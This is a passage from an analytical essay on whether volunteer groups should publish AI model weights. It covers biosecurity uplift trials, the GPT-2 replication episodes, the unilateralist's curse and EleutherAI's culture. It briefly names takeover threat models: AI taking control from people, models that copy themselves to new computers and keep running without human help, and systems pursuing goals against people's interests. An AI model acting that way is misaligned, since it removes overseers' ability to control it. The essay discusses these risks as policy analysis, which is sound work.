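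The figure is very uncertain. Greenblatt put the added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year, and he says COVID-19 killed around 30 million people. At exactly 0.1 per cent, that comes to an average of 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the chance would have to be about a third of a per cent, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19.

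For the second term, we assume that open-weight models usually reach a given ability about four months after closed ones, which is Epoch AI's average for 2026. The last row covers the case where nobody else publishes for another year.

| The group that publishes | When others publish an equally capable model | Months brought forward | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | 4 months later | 4 | About 33,000 |
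| Two years behind | 20 months earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Two years behind, but first to publish | 12 months later | 12 | About 100,000 |

An estimate of zero added harm is probably a little too low for the second group, because its model might run on cheaper machines or come with better instructions. If that added 1 per cent to the monthly harm for a year, about 1,000 more people would die. The two-year lag also exempts such a group only temporarily. In December 2026 it would be at the level of December 2024, before Claude Opus 4, but it would pass that model's level in the spring of 2027.

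The last row describes an easy mistake. The relevant measure is how far a group trails the best *published* weights, because a group far behind the leading companies can still be the first to give everyone a dangerous ability. When EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, more than a year and a half after GPT-3, it was the largest language model anyone could freely download. BLOOM, which was much larger, followed five months later, so judged by size, EleutherAI's release brought open access forward by up to five months. It did no catastrophic harm because the harm per month of earlier access was close to zero at that level of ability. The GPT-3 paper had little to do with it.

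Much of the benefit also depends on how many months earlier the release gives people access. If researchers can already download a better model, one from a group two years behind gives them no earlier access. The net effect is then the monthly benefit minus the monthly harm, multiplied by the months gained. Releasing late makes this effect smaller but doesn't change whether it is good or bad.

In 2022, EleutherAI could point to a small risk, because frontier organisations already had better models, and a real benefit, because outside researchers did not have them. By the end of 2026, those researchers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A volunteer group that publishes only weaker weights can no longer claim much safety benefit, although it may have other good reasons to publish, such as serving a neglected language. To make the safety argument, it has to offer something the stronger models lack,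 as Pythia did.

### A trial with 153 novices

The harm per month depends on whether a model helps people do things they could not have done with a search engine. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

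From late June to late August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters companies use to block dangerous requests, so the conditions were fairly close to using an open-weight model that doesn't refuse requests.

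Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three central tasks, compared with five people (6.6 per cent) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

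The result surprised both experts and practised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 of them for predictions, and the median forecast was that 27 per cent of the people with AI would finish. After they saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

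The trial supports EleutherAI's judgement about its early models. If the best systems of 2025 gave novices so little help, GPT-NeoX-20B can hardly have given them more. The trial is much less useful for deciding what to publish in 2026 or later.

The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, and tested separate steps rather than a whole project. They studied novices, so the result is weak evidence about trained biologists, who are better at spotting a wrong answer.

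The models have also changed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out why those with AI had failed at joining DNA. Much of the trouble began before the lab work started. Of the 60 people who ordered materials, only 29 had a workable plan, using both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

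Some people had read the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained only through practice. Judging by the notebooks, this was at most part of the explanation. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Like Rodriguez and colleagues, they write for SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks and may be inclined to see danger. Even so, a model that stops recommending the wrong materials would help a beginner.

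Tests on computers support the same conclusion. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, puts their advantage in accuracy at 4.16 times and notes that this is much larger than any advantage seen in the laboratory. Automation may narrow the gap between computer and laboratory results. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot that successfully joined DNA. The novices in the laboratory also had access to o4-mini, but they had to do the work by hand.

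Timing is a further difficulty for anyone who publishes weights. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed running such trials about twice a year and tightening a model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem. He added that this works only if a company can reverse its decisions. A group cannot withdraw weights once it has published them, so it would need to know about any problem before release.

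A new trial could change opinions quickly. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. Their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak rose to 0.7 per cent, more than twice the original forecast.

### When open release costs too much

Greenblatt did not oppose publishing such models, despite his estimate of 100,000 deaths a year. He worried most about AI systems taking control from people, which he considered about 30 per cent likely. He thought open weights might reduce that danger by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. This benefit, in his view, probably outweighed the deaths, but he called them "a large tax in blood" and said he would not campaign for anyone to publish.

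Greenblatt's estimates show why someone with his views might accept such a loss. He expected AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing that total by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and publishing weights could easily raise the total instead. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights may also help outsiders build more powerful AI, which he thinks is probably bad.

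His conclusion also depends on how governments and companies behave. He wrote that the deaths probably would not be worth it if they could be trusted to handle later risks well. Companies could remove much of the benefit of publishing weights by giving safety researchers better access to their closed models. For models at this level of ability, DNA suppliers could prevent most of the harm by checking their customers and orders more carefully.

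Greenblatt expected open release to become a bad idea once a model could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy itself to new computers and keep running there without human help. He was less certain about a model that significantly speeds up research into new biological weapons, but thought releasing it openly would probably be harmful too. His limits are based on what a model can do, which makes them far more practical than a limit of a quadrillion weights. They also require someone to test for those abilities before the model is uploaded.

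He said that a company takes a "unilateral and aggressive action" if it publishes weights that have a reasonable chance of helping amateurs make biological weapons, unless an impartial and legitimate body made the decision. A volunteer group would struggle to meet that condition, since the people who decide usually want to publish.

### Secrecy and defence

EleutherAI's final argument was about what it called attacks on our epistemic commons, meaning efforts to corrupt the information that people share. It said troll farms and social media algorithms were already doing this cheaply. EleutherAI compared language models to "Photoshop for text" and argued that society had learned to live with Photoshop without banning it. It dismissed restrictions as "security through obscurity", a computer security term for relying on attackers not knowing how a system works.

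The comparison with a secret software flaw is weaker than it looks. Programmers publish a flaw so that somebody can repair it, and they usually give the maker time to do so first. Publishing a model that can be used for attacks helps only if defenders can also use it quickly enough, which depends on the kind of harm.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws, since defenders could use the same tools to fix their own programs. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but fine-tuned open models made this much easier for those without skill, and the developers could not withdraw the models after release. EleutherAI's analogy therefore counts against its argument in this case.

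Even the judgement about software rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox show that this assumption is incomplete, because the model worked from the developers' own fixes before users had received them.

Companies revived the argument about secrecy in July 2026, after Kimi K3 alarmed American officials. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed. "Relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe," the companies wrote, because people can break into or misuse closed models, and outsiders may not notice when the models fail. These risks are real, but they do not show that open models are safer. Many of the companies, including Nvidia, also profit from open weights.

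Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent company that refused to join. Amodei explained the decision in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

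Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. He thought it made no difference whether such a government published its weights. This is close to EleutherAI's view that the richest actors are the most dangerous. His second fear was the misuse of models for cyberattacks and biological attacks, for which he thought open weights could be riskier because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from restrictions on its open competitors, so its opposition to a ban is more credible than its doubts about openness, though its concern about biological attacks is sound.

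To address the risk of misuse, Amodei proposed compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups. That exemption would probably cover every model a volunteer group has trained so far.

A group that lost the exemption could not easily pay for the tests itself. The trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took four people more than a year. That sum is over 60 per cent of EleutherAI's annual budget, which was less than $3 million. Adding a model to a trial that somebody else is already running costs much less, because most of the money goes on setting up the trial. A volunteer group could ask to join such a trial if its members were willing to withhold the weights until the results came in.

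## When one person or group can release alone

Withholding a model until somebody has tested it prevents no harm if another group publishes a similar one in the meantime. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the largest of the four versions, with 1.5 billion weights, to write misleading news and fake social media posts. It therefore published only the smallest at first and released the others in stages while it watched for misuse. By August, Connor Leahy in Munich and two students at Brown University had trained models the size of the largest version.

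### The copy that stayed private

Leahy was then an undergraduate, and helped found EleutherAI a year later. On 6 June, in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he promised to publish his copy of GPT-2 on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". Shevlane reports in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with AI researchers, that the project took Leahy about 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of processor time, which Google gave him for free. Leahy thought OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He also admitted that its secrecy had made GPT-2 more tempting to copy.

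Leahy emailed OpenAI when he announced the plan, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy. Clark explained how propagandists might use the model, with examples from Russia's annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously after that but still meant to publish. Then he spoke to a researcher at MIRI, who thought that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm. But the researcher argued that developers of later, much more dangerous systems would need time to check them, so the field should start getting used to caution now. Leahy changed his mind at once. He did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm, and on 13 June he announced that he would keep the model to himself.

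Leahy's copy turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. On one standard test, its perplexity was 109.47 and GPT-2's was 8.63, according to his *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019). Perplexity, the usual measure, is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each next word, so lower is better. Leahy doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. But he thought its faults were easy to fix and that someone could save a lot of computing by starting from his weights.

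One critic in an online discussion argued that withholding a broken model was purely symbolic, and that Leahy had done what made him look best after an embarrassing failure. Replying to a commenter under his own post, Leahy agreed that the decision was mostly symbolic. He said the failure had pushed him towards publishing, because it removed most of the danger. He still withheld the model to show good faith, because somebody would one day succeed in copying a dangerous model, and by then people should be used to cooperating.

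Pride may have played a part, but Leahy's reply has merit, because a symbolic act can be useful if other people follow it. Lawfare saw his decision as an attempt to build norms for responsible release, but the next people to copy the full model published it ten weeks later.

### The copy that came out

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students with no experience of building language models, put the weights of their copy of GPT-2 online for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2* gives two main reasons for the release. The first is that OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 protected people only if the model was hard to copy, and if two beginners could copy it, many others could too. The second is that defenders needed a large model, because such models were the best tool for detecting text written by other large models.

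They estimated that training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again supplied. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project had used ten times as much, mostly on variations that turned out worse than the first attempt, and that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. Their model was a real substitute for OpenAI's, scoring slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 on most tests but better than the second largest.

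The students had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and got no answer. They did not contact OpenAI's policy staff, who had talked to Leahy. A call might not have changed their minds, since they had thought about the risks and believed that publishing would help. But Leahy had also intended to publish at first, and two conversations persuaded him not to.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November. It reported that readers rated the largest version's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, which was already public. Researchers had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company said it was keeping to its original plan, but a senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the copies in circulation had contributed to the decision.

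Shevlane estimates that the staged release kept a model like the full GPT-2 out of malicious hands for about four to seven months. Leahy's decision not to release his model added nothing to that delay, because the model was too weak to matter. If it had been good, releasing it would have given the public a comparable model 52 days before the Brown students did. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 the price of training a model of that class from scratch had fallen to around $20.

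### The unilateralist's curse

Most of those who could have published a full-sized copy in the first half of 2019 chose not to, but it came out anyway. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain why this is to be expected in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning parties can do something alone, the most optimistic of them determines whether it happens. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other landowners could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

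The arithmetic is short. Suppose ten groups each hold a model that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that a given group gets it right is 0.9, and the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 65 per cent. In general, for *N* groups with an error rate of *p*, it is

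*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Groups able to publish | If each errs 10% of the time | If each errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% |

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the error rate from how bad the action is. Each party's estimate of its value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single party has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action worthwhile, and with four parties the chance that at least one does is about half. Nobody in the model is selfish, and the average estimate is accurate, but the action goes ahead if any one party thinks it worthwhile.

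### When a decision cannot be undone

Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also affects reversible actions, though less severely, because someone can clean up after the mistake. A group that wrongly withholds its weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take back weights it wrongly published.

An example with invented numbers shows how valuable waiting can be. A group thinks its model has a 90 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10 per cent chance of doing 50 units of harm. Publishing today would give an average net gain of 9 − 5 = 4 units. Suppose a three-month test would show for certain whether the model is harmful, but the delay would reduce the possible good from 10 units to 9. Waiting and publishing only if the model passed would give an average gain of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 units, about twice as much. The group would have much less reason to wait if it could withdraw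 the weights at the first sign of trouble.

Waiting is useful only if the group learns something in the meantime. OpenAI tried to do this with GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the release, describes staged release as a way to allow time to study the risks and benefits between releases of different model sizes.

Waiting also works only if other groups wait. If nine others have the same harmful model and the same 10 per cent error rate, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one of them publishes during the three months, in which case the first group's delay prevents nothing. A group that expects this may decide to skip the test. EleutherAI reasoned similarly when it claimed that the GPT-3 paper had already done nearly all the damage. This reasoning can be correct for each group separately and still make a bad release almost certain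 if they all adopt it.

### Talking, discounting and voting

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to do this.

The first is to share information before anyone acts, as Leahy did. This can fail because people may know the same facts and still disagree, or because the information is dangerous to spread. The people involved may also be unable to find one another. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it missed the two students who mattered most. It said it was often unclear whom to contact about unpublished work.

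The second is for each group to discount its own optimism. A group's decision makes a difference only if all the others hold back, so it should consider what their restraint suggests about the model. Suppose safe and harmful models are equally common and every group judges either kind correctly nine times in ten. Each judgement shifts the odds by a factor of nine. If one group thinks a model is safe and nine think it is harmful, the odds are about 43 million to one that it is harmful.

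*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the game theory, points out that if every group reasons this way, they all stay silent whatever they think, and nobody can learn anything from their silence. The stable solution is for a group that thinks the model is safe to publish only some of the time. With ten groups and these error rates, it should publish with a probability of about 26 per cent. Volunteer groups are unlikely to decide a release at random, and Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that people can manage this sort of reasoning. But a group can follow a rougher version of the rule: if it finds that it alone wants to publish, it should demand much stronger evidence than usual.

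The third is to keep one's opinion but let somebody else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought". The decision could go to a legal authority or a majority of those able to act. Even an arbitrary choice of judge, such as the tallest person in the group, would work if made in advance, because it stops the most optimistic from picking themselves. If the group can't vote, each party can imagine a vote and act only if it expects to win. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause held until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines.

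With ten groups that are right nine times in ten, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful model comes out | Chance that a safe model stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Each group follows its own judgement | 65% | Almost none |
| Each group discounts its own optimism | 23% | 7% |
| One group, chosen in advance, decides | 10% | 10% |
| At least six of the ten must approve | 0.01% | 0.2% |
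| All ten must approve | Almost none | 65% |

Voting performs best by a wide margin. The last row shows the reverse of the curse, because when everybody has a veto, the most pessimistic group decides. A safety rule that required unanimous consent would block most of the worthwhile releases.

### How well the model fits

Voting does so well in the table because the ten groups make independent mistakes. Real groups read the same papers and talk to the same people, so their mistakes tend to be correlated, which makes the curse milder but voting much less effective. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, a harmful model would be released 10 per cent of the time without a vote, instead of 65, but also 10 per cent of the time with one. If they shared one judgement in half of all cases and judged independently in the rest, the figures would be about 38 per cent without a vote and 5 per cent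 with one.

The decisions to hold back models in 2019 were correlated in this way. Hugging Face withheld its large model until OpenAI published, and one of its employees told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work it had borrowed. The Israeli company AI21 thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger but followed its lead out of respect. Nvidia kept its weights private to avoid bad publicity, according to the OpenAI employee. If these groups had voted that summer, they would have voted against publishing, and by that rule Gokaslan and Cohen should have waited. But most of the votes would have repeated OpenAI's opinion, so the students had some reason to count them as one.

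Groups follow each other's decisions to release models as well as their decisions to hold them back. In September 2019, researchers at the software company Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2. That same month, the makers of Grover, a model trained to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it, released its largest version, which they had withheld since May. They said the release would do little harm now that similar models were public. They were probably right, since each new release adds less risk than the one before. The first group to publish therefore has much more influence than any that follows.

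The groups able to publish are also a biased sample. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that some people are unable to act only because they judged the action a bad idea and never acquired the means, so a vote among those who can act will lean towards going ahead. An outsider would have learned very little from a vote among EleutherAI, BigScience and BigCode about whether a release was safe, because all three had largely decided to publish before they had a model. A vote that included the closed companies would have the opposite bias, because they sell access to competing models.

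In the model, everyone also wants what is best for the world. A norm that well-meaning people should doubt their own judgement has no effect on a sponsor with something to sell. According to Gokaslan, Google lent its processors to Leahy and to the Brown students largely because it wanted people to see that its chips could train language models. It asked the students to release their model quietly.

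### The case against deference

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that a general rule of conformity would do more harm than the curse. It lists people who did good by acting against prevailing opinion, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom. It argues that fear of punishment and loyalty to friends already discourage people from acting alone, so anyone who wants to stop an action should have to show the specific harm it would do.

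Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would surely have lost a vote on the leak among officials with access to them. They suggest the voters could include outsiders, who might have backed him. They also suspect that people remember lone actors who were right better than those who were wrong, and that scientists now face much less pressure to conform than before the Enlightenment.

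Judged by GPT-2 alone, the essay has the stronger argument, since the model did no great damage once it was public and stricter deference would have kept a harmless tool from researchers for longer. But the risks from GPT-2 were everyday harms, not catastrophic ones. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a better way to decide when deference is worthwhile. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the problem. The curse matters when no later check will catch the mistake, which Armstrong expects with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technology. In 2016 he thought future AI would combine all three, though AI at the time did not.

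A group can't recall weights once they are published, so any review has to happen before release. For a model that could at worst write spam, a group can reasonably trust its own judgement and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. If a model might help someone make a pathogen, the group should seek agreement from people who don't share its reasons for publishing, even though this will sometimes delay a safe model by months.

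### Inside a collective

The same problem can arise within a volunteer group. Suppose the group debates whether to release a model and decides against it, but twenty members have copies of the weights. If each has a 2 per cent chance of uploading them anyway, the chance that at least one does is 33 per cent. Discussion reduces this risk only if it makes individual members less likely to upload the weights.

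A member who has heard the objections to a release, and knows that most colleagues share them, has good reason to hesitate before releasing the model alone, and often will. But some people see a decision to keep something secret as part of the problem. In the 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, although every government that knew it had kept it secret. The staff believed that secrecy was fueling the Cold War. Someone who joined a group because they believe in open models might see a vote against release the same way.

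Discussion among members also makes their judgements more alike, so a group that starts out in favour of publishing may simply become more confident in that view. Leahy changed his mind after talking to people outside his project who disagreed with him. People could raise similar disagreements in EleutherAI's public channels, but this gave them no power to delay an upload.

The number of people with the files therefore matters as much as the quality of the debate. BigScience's volunteers had no direct access to the supercomputer, so few of them could have taken a copy of BLOOM before its release. In the simplest form of training over the internet, every participant has a recent copy. If each of a hundred participants had the same 2 per cent chance of publishing the weights, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87 per cent, whatever the group had decided.

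## How views on catastrophic risk form and change

A large AI company can pay a team to judge whether a model is dangerous, but neither EleutherAI nor BigScience had a department for catastrophic risk when they published their best-known models. EleutherAI members' views on the subject depended on who joined and left, what people discussed on the server, and whom members met elsewhere.

### Who joined

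EleutherAI's early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. According to Phang and colleagues, they wanted a model like GPT-3 to be public partly so that its dangers would not be "hidden behind closed doors". Anyone who joined for that reason already thought that large models might be dangerous and that publishing them would help, so the group did not have to persuade them of either.

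Gabriel Alfour, a French programmer, became concerned about catastrophic risk after using GPT-3, then studied AI and joined EleutherAI, where he met Connor Leahy, according to ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy*.

In EleutherAI's anniversary history, Shivanshu Purohit describes focusing on AI safety "for the first time in my life" after joining, and credits the group's general interest in alignment. This is the clearest documented case of EleutherAI changing someone's mind about AI safety. But it is one person's account in a celebratory post, and Purohit later helped run the institute. Members who heard the same conversations without changing their views had little reason to write about it.

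### Talk on the server

EleutherAI set aside part of its server for alignment. Members discussed technical problems and new papers there and ran reading groups for beginners. Phang and colleagues mention a curriculum adapted from a Cambridge course on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Members did almost everything in writing, except for regular voice sessions for the reading groups and for alignment.

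The server had few general channels, so conversations about different subjects mixed together. Phang and colleagues admit this could be chaotic, but they thought it spread ideas. A programmer who came to fix the training software could easily end up reading an argument about whether AI would kill everyone.

Much of the talk about catastrophic risk was joking. A visitor quoted in EleutherAI's history called the server "an unexpectedly terrifying place", where people moved cheerfully from practical work to discussing how AI would take the Earth apart. A member who posted as bmk compared the situation to a Manhattan Project with hardly any money, staffed by "random nobodies from the internet" and racing five Soviet Unions. The jokes made a frightening subject easy to bring up, but they make it hard to tell how many people meant what they said.

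Leahy wanted the server to have this effect. In a 2022 interview he said that EleutherAI had "street cred" with machine-learning researchers because its members built models, and that it had made alignment a high-status subject among them. He knew several professors who had come for the large models and left thinking that alignment might be important. This is probably a good way to spread a belief, whether or not the belief is true.

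Leahy also said that four of five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI went into alignment. His count covers only core members, and it doesn't show how many of the four already cared about alignment. Clearer Thinking (2023), a podcast that had Leahy as a guest, introduced EleutherAI as a gateway for people to "upskill and learn about alignment". The skills they gained could also help them build more capable models.

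EleutherAI did not require its members to agree. *Why release a large language model*, its 2021 post defending publication, warned that it did not cover everything members believed. It invited readers with concerns to the alignment channel, "where we love to talk about this kind of stuff for hours".

### An estimate of what the talk was worth

The interviewer who spoke to Leahy in 2022 tried to work out whether EleutherAI had done more good than harm. The unit was the harm done by OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and each of eight effects got a range that the interviewer thought 80 per cent likely to contain the true value. Grouped together, the ranges add up as follows, with negative numbers for harm:

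| Effect | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, more interest in large models, and possible future releases | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| More people interested in alignment, and careers changed | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Total | −1.0 | +3.3 |

Without the third row, the total would range from −1.9 to just below zero. The favourable result therefore depends almost entirely on EleutherAI having changed people's minds, and very little on the usefulness of its models.

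The numbers are guesses, and some of the benefits overlap. A professor who became interested in alignment on the server might be counted twice, as a converted researcher and as part of the value of having such a place. The interviewer had also become more sympathetic to the group after talking to its members for hours. Still, the estimate shows how much of the case for EleutherAI could depend on a claim nobody has measured.

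### Laboratories and funders

In 2019, conversations with people at OpenAI and MIRI helped change Leahy's mind about publishing his copy of GPT-2. By 2022 he could message Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and get a reply. Meeting people who were trying to build very powerful AI seems to have improved his opinion of them more than his opinion of their plans. He said they were "overwhelmingly very reasonable people", though he thought they might be badly wrong.

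Contact with the industry also gave Leahy a way to act on his views. In the autumn of 2021, Nat Friedman, then head of GitHub, offered to help EleutherAI and gave it money. Friedman asked Leahy over coffee in Germany whether he had ever thought of starting a company. Leahy then planned a trip to California to talk to Friedman's friends and to funders who might support work on AI risk. He founded Conjecture in March 2022.

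Funders could influence what a volunteer group worked on without changing anyone's mind. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, recalled turning down an application for EleutherAI because most of its work looked likely to make AI more capable. The fund said it would be interested in paying some of the same people to study alignment. A volunteer who took such an offer might seem to have changed their views on risk, when the main change was that someone would now pay for alignment work.

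### Who left

Three groups of researchers had left to start their own organisations by the time EleutherAI wrote its second history. Leahy and Sid Black, two of its three founders, had started Conjecture with Alfour. Other members set up communities around a single project or a subject such as biology.

Some of these communities may have been more committed to openness than EleutherAI. In the same 2022 interview, Leahy said a few groups that had split off from EleutherAI, or were "distant cousins" of it, believed in publishing everything, and he strongly disagreed with them. If people with firm views in either direction tend to leave, the remaining members will agree more with one another even if nobody changes their mind.

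There is little evidence that people left EleutherAI because they disagreed about risk. Many took paid jobs, and Leahy himself complained that volunteers would not do boring work. He also stayed connected to the group. *The view from 30,000 feet*, a 2023 post announcing the new institute, lists him on the institute's board. It also says the institute planned more alignment projects that year, so EleutherAI was still interested in the subject after two founders who worried about risk had left.

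### What worried BigScience and LAION

Phang and colleagues acknowledged that LAION had released a detector for pornographic and other unsuitable images, and that BigScience had chosen its licence with possible harms in mind. But they thought EleutherAI differed in its attention to technical alignment and to the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

BigScience's papers broadly support this description, since they concentrate on privacy, authors' rights, bias and neglected languages. Those priorities made sense for a project that had recruited linguists, lawyers, librarians and social scientists, who knew about harms to particular people and could reduce them by changing the data or the licence. BLOOM could produce biased text as soon as it was released, and hardly anyone thought it could cause a global catastrophe. LAION was best known for collecting images,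 so a filter for unsuitable ones dealt with a problem its users would soon meet.

EleutherAI was more worried about extinction but put fewer conditions on its users, releasing GPT-NeoX-20B under a permissive licence. These positions are compatible. Beren (2023), in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment*, argued that scams and propaganda add to problems societies already handle, while the main existential danger comes from AI systems that pursue their own goals against people's interests. On that view, a model too weak to do so is safe enough to publish, and outsiders may learn something useful from it. Forbidding certain uses in a licence would not stop a system that people could no longer control.

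BigScience, by contrast, expected people and institutions to cause most of the harm, and a licence can at least set limits on what they may do. Both groups published their models, so their different fears affected the terms of release more than the decision to release. Such differences did not stop groups from working together either. Biderman told the US Senate that EleutherAI shared a major grant of computing time on the American government's largest supercomputer with LAION and the Canadian institute Mila.

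A lack of interest in existential risk did little harm in 2022 because the models were weak. It could become a problem if a group later trains a much stronger model and none of its members are used to asking how people could misuse the model or what it could do without human control.

### Conjecture's rule of secrecy

Leahy denied that founding Conjecture meant he had turned against open models. He said EleutherAI had never believed in publishing everything and had always judged each case separately. In a 2022 interview for *Episode 3* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast, he said that releasing language models of EleutherAI's size did more good than harm. He compared them to electricity, which people were right not to ban, but said this did not mean everyone should have nuclear weapons.

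Leahy also said that EleutherAI had made at least two discoveries about improving AI before anyone else and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer, which the group later published. Leahy is the only source for this account, and it is somewhat hard to reconcile with the fact that nearly every channel on the group's server was public. If his account is accurate, a few members could keep a finding secret far more easily than the group could withhold a model it had already promised.

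Conjecture made secrecy the default. It would publish a model only if it saw a good reason in that particular case, and it was cautious about publishing research findings too. Leahy reasoned that someone trying to make a model safer might stumble on a simple change that made it five times as efficient. Nobody could take such an idea back after publication, so he wanted staff to consider the consequences first. He still expected to publish much of the company's work, especially on interpretability.

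He wanted a workplace where "it costs you zero social capital to be concerned about keeping something secret". He had heard that safety staff at the AI company DeepMind met resistance when they tried to hold back a paper on training models more efficiently. The problem is worse in a volunteer group that exists to publish models, because a member who objects disappoints friends who have worked unpaid for months. Conjecture also had employees, whom it could require to keep secrets.

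According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Conjecture reported that many other organisations had praised the policy but none had publicly committed to a similar one.

### Leahy's move towards a ban

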